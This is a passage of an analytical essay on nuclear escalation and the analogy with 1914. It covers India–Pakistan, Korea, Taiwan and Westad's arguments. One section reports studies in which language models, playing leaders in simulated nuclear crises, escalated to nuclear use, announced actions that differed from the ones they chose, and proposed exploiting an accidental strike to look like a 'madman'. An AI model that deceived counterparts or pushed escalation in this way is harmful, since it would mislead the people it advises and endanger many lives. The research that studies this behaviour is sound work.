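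AI could also make it harder to know what is happening. It adds to the information overload on leaders, who may fall back on mental shortcuts, and it makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce. Faster and more accurate conventional weapons also make attacks on nuclear forces more tempting. Rivals have not yet worked out where such weapons belong on the escalation ladder, which makes inadvertent escalation more likely.

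A third party could exploit automated warning and AI advice to cause escalation. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, recalls that in 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false, and the matter ended there.

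This account is plausible but mostly theoretical. Johnson acknowledges that nobody has tested how modern disinformation would work in a nuclear crisis, and his examples did not depend on AI. The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 was a human mistake. Johnson also blames false images on social media for bringing India and Pakistan close to conflict in 2019, but the Pulwama bombing would have led to demands for retaliation anyway.

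### Nuclear crises between language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves in a crisis using language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

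On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast the other side's move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

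By Payne's count, 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, and 76% reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. The first figure may be slightly too high because it seems to include every action above a certain value, including two that are only threats. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear move, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. Human teams in Schneider and colleagues' games were far more cautious, although those games used different scenarios.

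| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear attack | Average forecast error, in points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 85 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 149 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 97 | 11% |

Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but their accuracy is hard to judge because the steps on the scale are uneven. At the lower end, 85 points is more than the distance from withdrawing all forces to launching a full-scale conventional assault, while near the top it is less than one step. The worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one, Claude had almost won with one turn left, and it wrote in its notes that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat was a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic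 attack and won.

Payne built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear step, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps higher, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen the step just below an all-out attack. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents. In one game, Gemini proposed in its notes to exploit the "madman" impression that an accident had created. India, by contrast, admitted its misfire in 2022.

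### How far the game produced the result

Payne's rules and prompts encouraged escalation. More escalatory actions won territory, and threats to destroy cities earned their full value only after one side had used nuclear weapons at a lower level. An all-out nuclear attack could win the game if the other side did not launch one on the same turn, even though the weaker state had 347 warheads. No real leader would call that a victory. The game left out most of *D*, the loss in a disaster in the brinkmanship formula.

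The prompts also encouraged escalation. One told the models that the side striking first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Others warned that backing down would lose allies or bring down the government, so it is not surprising that no model made concessions. Payne answers that the framing cannot have dictated the results, because different models behaved very differently under the same prompts. That is good reason to believe the models differ, but it does not explain why nearly every game went nuclear, since every model played under the same rules.

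GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. The deadlines may have created time pressure like that of 1914, but those scenarios also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime, and Payne accepts that the two effects cannot be fully separated. The percentages are also rough because there were only 21 games.

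### Asking models what a state should do

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler method, giving eight models written scenarios and asking each to recommend a course of action. The 76 scenarios about escalation offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffled the order of the options and varied which country the model was advising.

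The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Gemini had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%), so an average can hide opposite tendencies. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the two countries' actual policies also differ.

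Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so their methods can be compared. A model that independently chose nuclear use in 2% of its answers would do so at least once in about 20% of eleven-turn games. GPT-5.2 did so in every deadline game. The rules, the pressure and the opponent's moves seem to account for most of the difference, so a government can't use either study's percentages to predict how the same model would behave as an adviser.

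The unstable answers may matter more for real advice. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and one who wants it can keep asking. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent model.

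The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 8% or 23% is high. It also doesn't let models ask for more information, which a government should do first when it suspects an accident. In a rerun of some questions that let models reject every option, the models did so in 19% of the escalation answers, mostly to suggest combinations of the original choices.

### Forecasting the war with Iran

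Neither study tested whether models can understand a real crisis. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tried to do so with the war that began when Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. All five models they tested had finished training before the war began. They picked eleven points in time between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news published before each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check.

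Li and colleagues scored each answer by how close its probability came to the outcome, with 1 as a perfect score and 0.5 for always saying 50%. The average was 0.72. Models did best on economic effects such as gas prices (0.79) and worse on thresholds and political signals (0.67 for each), the subjects that matter most for unintended escalation. Exaggerating confidence can raise the expected score. A forecaster who correctly thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming certainty. Li and colleagues treat the scores as supporting evidence and do not use them to rank the models.

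On the day before the attack, the models had to interpret the American military build-up. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks and treated the build-up mainly as leverage, while Claude answered that it had created momentum that would be hard to stop. But four days after the attack, when the questions were about how far the war would spread, Claude had the lowest score of any model. Several models also described how a stray missile might hit a NATO base or a Chinese tanker and draw in other powers, so their answers did at least cover accidental escalation.

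### Advice is different from control

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody proposes it. The more realistic concern is that a model will influence the intelligence summary or list of options that reaches the person who decides. None of the three studies had a human make the final decision, so they cannot show whether advisers would catch or repeat a model's mistake. Companies have also replaced many of the models they tested with newer ones, which may behave differently.

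AI's influence will probably grow slowly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the military effects of AI depend on how organisations use it, and that armed forces absorb new technology much more slowly than companies produce it. If that is right, governments have years rather than months to agree on limits.

### What governments have promised

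In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made similar statements. Perry World House reports that, as of November 2026, governments had disavowed launches by machine but had not formally committed to renounce them.

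The promises are also vague. Kimball notes that governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account. A president who approved a launch after three minutes, on the advice of software that nobody had time to question, would have kept the promise. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements need to turn the principle into practical safeguards. Kimball suggests automatic "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, and less reliance on plans for prompt retaliation. Relying less on prompt retaliation would probably do more to prevent accidents, because it would give people time to find a mistake, whether a person or a machine had made it.

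In September 2026 an American and a Chinese expert proposed joint steps on military uses of AI in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The News International, they worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other government was involved. If nobody had ordered the interference, any resulting escalation would be accidental, and a promise about who launches nuclear weapons would not cover it.

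Some governments may prefer not to make such a promise. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments, as Payne summarises them, suggest that an automated threat may be more believable because people have less power to call it off. This is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation already works on a similar principle. But rivals cannot easily inspect launch software, so a state could lie about whether it had automated its weapons. If Reiter is right that states avoid giving up control, most would probably keep a human in charge for their own sake.

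## Where does the comparison with 1914 hold, and where does it mislead?

An American president, Japanese and Pakistani prime ministers and European officials have cited 1914 as a warning, but people have drawn opposite lessons from it.

### Who has compared their own time with 1914

In October 1962 the heads of the American armed services all advised President Kennedy to attack Cuba. One reason he hesitated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* (2014), was that he had just read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*. He told his inner circle to read it and had copies sent to officers at American bases around the world, according to History News Network. His brother Robert recalled him saying that he did not want anyone to write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*. Kennedy thought that miscalculation was an even greater danger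 in 1962 than it had been in 1914, according to the Library of America (2012).

Tuchman's book was an odd guide to how wars begin. She deliberately left out most of Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia, so readers learn little about its decision to go to war, the most clearly deliberate one of the crisis. It is also uncertain how much the book influenced Kennedy. Much of the evidence comes from his brother Robert and from Theodore Sorensen, who removed the missile deal from Robert's memoir. Kennedy also had a practical reason for caution, because his air force could not promise to destroy every missile in Cuba.

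Cold War strategists used 1914 mainly to argue about weapons. Schelling thought it showed how dangerous a crisis becomes when armies gain by starting first. Van Evera's article on the cult of the offensive appeared in 1984, when both superpowers were building missiles accurate enough to threaten each other's silos. Schelling and Van Evera both wanted forces that could safely wait. Around the same time, the Harvard scholars Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye called people "owls" if they feared loss of control more than weakness or provocation. Owls usually cited 1914, while hawks preferred the Munich agreement of 1938.

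In 2014, the centenary of the war's outbreak, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, compared the rivalry between Japan and China to the one between Britain and Germany, to suggest that China's military build-up was pushing East Asia towards war. The American political scientist Christopher Layne drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that Britain had refused to make room for a rising Germany and that the United States should make room for China. Keck reports both arguments in *The Great Myth* and objects that they treat an intended war as one Europe stumbled into.

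Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, spoke of the escalation behind both world wars during the 2019 crisis with India, according to The Week's *All wars are miscalculated* (2019). In September 2025 European officials told Politico that the war in Ukraine could produce a "Franz Ferdinand moment", a sudden escalation that would draw in the whole continent. The historian Alexey Uvarov answered them in *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy*.

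### Westad's version

The fullest recent comparison is *The Coming Storm* (2026) by Odd Arne Westad, a historian at Yale. He told the Stimson Center in an interview, *Why Today Looks Like 1914* (2026), that he wrote the book because comparisons of the present to the Cold War irritated him. The Cold War had two main sides with rival economic systems, whereas today several powers compete within one world economy, as they did before 1914. Westad compares the United States to Britain, as a leading power that has come to resent the international system it built. He compares China to imperial Germany, which industrialised within a generation and wanted to lead its region, and Russia to Austria-Hungary, a declining power that could drag a stronger partner into war.

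Westad's main fear is that several regional conflicts will merge during an unforeseen crisis. He would therefore end small wars before they spread, and he considers Taiwan the most dangerous possible trigger. His interviewer, Peter Slezkine, objected that recent wars have stayed separate. China did not join the fighting between India and Pakistan, and neither China nor Russia entered the war over Iran. Westad answered that the Boer War and the Balkan Wars also stayed regional before a later crisis spread. That is true, but on this reasoning a war that stays regional is not evidence for or against his theory. Slezkine's examples are at least modest evidence that today's powers are good at keeping out of one another's wars.

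Reviewers disagree about Westad's book. The Lowy Institute's reviewer found it sober and took its comparison with 1914 as a warning rather than a prediction. Law & Liberty's *Are We Back to 1914?* calls the analogy muddled and complains that he hedges his judgements.

### What a single case can show

The comparison with 1914 is a good reason to think that a present-day crisis may also end in war only if the features the two cases share helped to cause the First World War and nothing in the present case would prevent a repetition. Germany before 1914 and China in recent decades both grew rich quickly, but that matters only if rapid growth helped to cause the war. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack might prevent a repetition even if every other feature matched.

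Even a perfect match between 1914 and a nuclear crisis would show only that such a war can happen. To learn how often it does, one also has to look at similar crises that ended peacefully. *Inevitability and War* (Nye, 2014) lists four in the decade before the First World War: Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908, Morocco again in 1911 and the Balkans in 1912. Governments managed all of them without a general war. If the risk was 40% in each crisis, four peaceful crises in a row would have happened about one time in eight. If it was 2%, a war within five crises, counting 1914, would have happened about one time in ten. The record is therefore compatible with either figure, and anyone who looks only at 1914 will tend to favour the higher one.

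*An Identity of Opinion* (May and Williamson, 2007) reports that historians are still far from clear about what the leaders of 1914 understood to be happening. A conclusion about Taiwan that depends on what the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wanted is therefore no more secure than the evidence about his aims.

In ThePrint's *China can exploit the US fear of nuclear escalation*, the Indian political scientist Rajesh Rajagopalan calls analogies suspect but unavoidable, because leaders cannot treat every crisis as entirely new. He suggests asking which parts of each analogy are useful. The Second World War, for example, grew out of separate regional conflicts that merged over more than two years, which is closer to what Westad fears than the spread of a single quarrel in the summer of 1914. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, Westad rejects the 1930s as a model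 because the world has not recently been through a cataclysmic war or a global depression. Their absence is a good reason to expect less hatred between peoples than in 1939, but it has little to do with whether regional wars can merge.

### Five features compared

| Feature | July 1914 | Today | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to move first | Germany's war plan lost value with every day of Russian preparation | Strong in Korea; weaker where nuclear forces could survive an attack | Partial |
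| Alliances | Two groups of great powers, with Britain uncommitted | Formal American alliances; looser partnerships among China, Russia and others | Partial |
| Shared fear of catastrophe | Some leaders foresaw ruin but still hoped to win | Leaders know that a nuclear war could destroy their own capitals | Poor |
| Preventive thinking | Germans feared Russia's strength after about 1917 | Several Asian powers worry about the future balance | Partial |
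| Attack by a group linked to a neighbouring state | Sarajevo | Pahalgam and earlier attacks in India | Good |

**Pressure to move first.** Nye thinks the railway timetables of 1914 did not cause the war but made it harder for leaders to buy time. India and Pakistan had more time in 2001–02 because neither had a plan that required it to attack as soon as it mobilised. They kept huge armies facing each other for months and then sent them home. Korea resembles 1914 much more closely, since both sides plan to strike before the other can. Missiles also work faster than railways, and Europe's leaders failed to find a settlement even with 37 days between the assassination in Sarajevo and Britain's declaration of war.

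Rigid alliances are usually blamed for dragging Europe into war in 1914, but Westad thinks the problem was too little cooperation, since even Britain's intentions were unclear to many observers, according to Position Papers' *Setting the stage for another global conflict* (2026). Uvarov adds that Paris and St Petersburg each doubted the other's reliability and acted more boldly to keep the other's loyalty. NATO members have a joint command and consult constantly, so they know far more about one another's plans than the allies of 1914 did. Outside NATO, however, doubts about American protection have helped to produce South Korea's plans for striking the North.

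In the 2014 discussion paper *Managing Crisis and Preventing Conflict*, the Australian analyst Rory Medcalf found no pair of opposing alliances in Asia and no regional power willing, like Serbia or Austria-Hungary, to entangle a larger ally in its risks. The second point is now much weaker, because in 2024 North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia and sent troops to fight against Ukraine. The treaty gives Russia a stake in a Korean war that it did not have when Medcalf was writing.

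Nye writes that nuclear weapons give leaders "the equivalent of a crystal ball" that shows what the world would look like after escalation. He suggests that the emperors of 1914 might have been more prudent if they had foreseen losing their thrones by 1918. But some people in 1914 did foresee disaster. Uvarov notes that the British prime minister, H.H. Asquith, was writing of "Armageddon" in July, and that French and Russian generals spoke of a war of extermination. Others thought such a war too costly to happen. *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War* (Neiberg, 2018) mentions the many books of the period that predicted an end to major wars for that reason.

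Nuclear weapons still make the present different from 1914. A general in 1914 could expect a terrible war and hope to win it, and his capital would probably survive the first months. A leader who starts a nuclear war against an opponent with a second-strike capability can expect to lose cities within the hour, however well the army is doing.

Leaders can foresee how terrible a nuclear war would be, but not which step would lead to one. They hold back because of the expected loss, which is the size of the disaster multiplied by its likelihood. A 1% chance of losing 3,000 is an expected loss of 30, the same as a 30% chance of losing 100. If a government survives a few air strikes and concludes that the chance is only 0.1%, the loss it expects falls from 30 to 3, although a nuclear war would be just as terrible. Many Indian analysts reasoned roughly this way after May 2025.

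**Preventive thinking.** In the 1890s Russia would have needed two or three months to bring its whole army to the German front. Nye writes that by 1910 it needed eighteen days, and that by 1916 Germany might have had to abandon its plan for a war on two fronts. He thinks Germany might then have been more careful about backing Austria-Hungary. Westad's advice to buy time relies on similar reasoning. But Moltke thought Germany was running out of time, so a side that expects to be weaker later could see a policy of delay as a trap.

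In Keck's summary, Copeland argues that states start great wars when they are still militarily superior but expect to decline. In Asia that would make the United States or Japan the likely attacker, not China. As a mild example, Keck thinks Japan bought the disputed Senkaku Islands from their private owner in 2012 partly because its officers expected to be able to defend them then but not five or ten years later. Westad reports that many people in Beijing now view India's growth as Germans once viewed Russia's. Acting on such fears would be much harder than in 1914, because a preventive attack on a nuclear power would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons.

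### Sarajevo and Pahalgam

The closest match to 1914 is India and Pakistan, and critics of the comparison have accepted this parallel most readily. Medcalf called the two countries the logical modern parallel for terrorism as a cause of war. He doubted that India's restraint would end under Modi, who had just taken office, but India struck across the Line of Control in 2016 and has bombed Pakistan twice since.

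Franz Ferdinand's assassins got their weapons from the Black Hand, a secret society led by the head of Serbian military intelligence, Dragutin Dimitrijević. Neiberg writes that Austria-Hungary's leaders saw the murder as what people would now call state-sponsored terrorism. After the Pahalgam attack, Modi promised to "identify, track, and punish every terrorist and their backers". Brussels Signal's *Kashmir twinned with Sarajevo* (2025) compares those words with the first threats from Vienna.

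| Role | In 1914 | Nearest equivalent in 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state attacked | Austria-Hungary | India | India announced a limited punishment; Austria-Hungary wanted to end Serbia as a threat |
| The state blamed | Serbia | Pakistan | Serbia needed a protector; Pakistan has nuclear weapons |
| The first state's partner | Germany | The United States | Washington promised India no support in a wider war |
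| The second state's partner | Russia | China, Pakistan's main arms supplier | China did not mobilise |

The difference between Austria-Hungary's aims and India's matters a great deal. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, wrote that the empire had to fight Serbia to save itself, not to avenge the archduke. Serbia could hardly have satisfied a government with that aim. India, by contrast, hit nine sites and said it would stop there if Pakistan did.

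India and Pakistan also had more options short of fighting. According to Religion Unplugged's *India And Pakistan Must Step Back From The Edge Of War*, India suspended the Indus treaty, cancelled visas and closed the main land crossing, while Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian flights, halted trade and expelled diplomats. These steps let both governments look firm for two weeks without killing anyone. Austria-Hungary used its weeks of delay to prepare an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject.

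Neither crisis produced an inquiry that both sides accepted, but the refusals came from opposite sides. In 1914 Serbia, the accused state, refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an inquiry, while in 2025 Pakistan, the accused state, offered a neutral inquiry and India refused. India had reasons for refusing, since it had gained little from sharing evidence after the Mumbai attack, but an inquiry would have given both governments more time.

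The comparison misleads most about where the danger lies. The war of 1914 became a catastrophe by widening, as one great power after another joined. India and Pakistan could reach a catastrophe by escalating a war between themselves, even if no other state joined. In 2025, a diplomat guided by the comparison with 1914 would have watched Beijing and Washington for signs of involvement, when the more urgent question was how Pakistan's generals understood the explosions at Nur Khan air base. Outside powers did become involved, but mainly to end the fighting.

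### Did anyone choose the war they got?

Critics have a strong case against the view that leaders stumbled blindly into war in 1914. *A Rising Power & the Coming of a Great War* (2014) attributes the war to poor choices, not to forces beyond the control of decision-makers. Keck follows Copeland in treating the war as German policy and finds this reassuring. He reasons that if wars come from decisions, Asia can have crises as bad as Sarajevo and stay at peace as long as no state thinks war is in its interest.

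Neiberg agrees that Austria-Hungary wanted a war, but this does not reassure him. Its leaders expected sympathy over the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife. They thought Russia would hesitate and Britain and France would be distracted, and hoped to crush Serbia before anyone could intervene. Neiberg thinks Europe's leaders were not unusually incompetent. They had planned for one kind of crisis and got another, which he thinks could happen to competent people today.

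Vienna chose a war with Serbia, but the war that followed was very different. Nye describes four smaller wars that might have happened instead: one between Austria-Hungary and Serbia only, a German war on one front, a war on two fronts without Britain, and a war without the United States. Some Germans, such as Moltke, favoured a preventive war, but he thinks the evidence shows that the key leaders did not plan one. Copeland would dispute that. Nye also denies that the war was purely accidental, because Austria-Hungary went to war on purpose.

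If Austria-Hungary's leaders thought there was a 30% chance that Russia would fight, and a 50% chance that Britain would then join in, they were accepting a 15% risk of a general war to get a small one. They would be responsible for taking that risk, even though they had not chosen the result. Keck's reassurance therefore depends on the wrong condition, that no state wants a great war. Peace requires that no state wants even a small war that could grow, which is much less likely.

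Westad worries about China for this reason. He thinks its leaders would be strongly tempted to use force over Taiwan, Korea or the South China Sea if they believed they could avoid a larger war with another great power. His description of 1914 is not always consistent, though. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, James Lindsay concludes from their conversation that countries can move towards a war that nobody wants, but he also quotes Westad as saying that some people in 1914 thought war would be better "now rather than later". Those people did want a war, at least in preference to the later one they expected.

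### Can expecting a war help to cause it?

Nye's oldest example is from ancient Greece, where Corcyra, a naval power in dispute with Corinth, asked Athens for an alliance. Accepting would endanger the truce between Athens and Sparta, Corinth's ally. According to Thucydides, the Athenians accepted because most of them believed war was coming anyway and wanted Corcyra's ships on their side. Their belief that war was inevitable therefore helped to bring it about.

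Nye explains this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5. A partner who has been cheated never cooperates again. If there is a probability *w* that the game continues after each round, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperating is better when *w* is above 0.5. At *w* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating 14, while at *w* = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. So two governments that expect peace to continue can keep a bargain they would break if they thought war was near, even if nothing else had changed.

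Uvarov makes a similar argument about Europe, drawing on Clark. By the spring of 1914, he writes, many governments took growing confrontation for granted, and leaders came to think that fate left them no choice. He believes that looking for a "Franz Ferdinand moment" in Ukraine risks repeating this fatalism. Fatalism also helped leaders excuse themselves afterwards. In 1918 Grey, who had been British foreign secretary in 1914, said he had come to think that no individual could have prevented the war.

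There is evidence on the other side, some of it in Nye's article. In June 1914 British battleships were on a friendly visit to the German port of Kiel, and their crews were strolling on the quay with German sailors when they heard about the assassination in Sarajevo. Nye also lists complacency about peace among the causes of the war. Fatalism and complacency could both have been present, since Moltke and Jagow expected a war with Russia and most Europeans did not, but it is hard to say how much difference either made. Russia's railways also gave Germany a real reason for fear. During the Cold War many people expected a nuclear war, and their expectation did not bring one about.

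Fatalism about war is less dangerous when the enemy has a secure second-strike capability. By the earlier formula for striking first, a government facing such an enemy will wait even if it thinks war is very likely. Fatalism would therefore be most dangerous in a place like Korea, where both sides think they could gain by moving first.

Comparisons with the past can unintentionally produce fatalism. Allison's book on rising and declining powers recommended seeking agreement where possible and postponing disputes that governments could not settle. But Michael Feinberg, a former FBI officer who worked on China, recalls that people in government concluded from it that war with China was inevitable and that they should prepare (Feinberg, Westad and Patja, 2026, *Arne Westad on 'The Coming Storm'*). This is one official's memory, but it is a fair warning to anyone who writes about 1914. Kennedy's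 case suggests that the comparison can also have the opposite effect. Tuchman's account of 1914 persuaded him that blunders cause wars, so he tried to avoid them. Even Nye (2021) has since warned Americans about sleepwalking into war with China, while arguing that they should not give in to fear.

### Reassurance or deterrence

If Europe went to war in 1914 because frightened governments misread one another, the lesson is to reassure rivals. The National Interest's *China and America* describes a "perception spiral" in which British liberals came to see Germany as implacably hostile, and suggests that Americans are making the same mistake about China. If Germany wanted the war, however, reassurance would have encouraged it, and the lesson is to threaten rivals earlier and more clearly. Each policy is dangerous if the other reading is right, a problem Jervis described in contrasting the spiral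 and deterrence models.

Westad draws lessons about both deterrence and reassurance from 1914. He argues that Germany would have been less likely to declare war if it had been sure that Britain would fight, so explicit guarantees deter better than vague ones. Domino Theory's review of his book objects that a clear American promise to defend Taiwan would provoke China to retaliate and so damage the communication that Westad also wants. To reassure each side, Westad wants Washington to declare that it will never support Taiwanese independence, and Beijing to state that it would attack only if Taiwan formally declared independence.

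In principle, a government can make both kinds of promise at once. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the opponent believes that complying will keep it safe. The United States could promise to resist an invasion of Taiwan and also promise not to support Taiwanese independence, since the first promise concerns what China does and the second what Taiwan does. This combination suits the reading of 1914 as a gamble, because a government tempted by a small war needs to know that the war would not stay small and that it would lose nothing vital by holding back.

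A commitment meant to deter one side can also make the other less cautious. If Grey had told Berlin in early July that Britain would fight, Russia and France might have learned of it and become less willing to compromise. An American guarantee could similarly embolden politicians in Taipei, which is one reason Washington has kept its position vague for so long.

The comparison with 1914 might not encourage India or Pakistan to reassure the other. An Indian could see 1914 as a case of a state letting its officers arm terrorists, and conclude that Pakistan must expect punishment. A Pakistani could see it as a case of a larger neighbour using a murder as an excuse for war, and conclude that India must expect retaliation. Both would be drawing on real events, and both would have a reason to hit harder next time.
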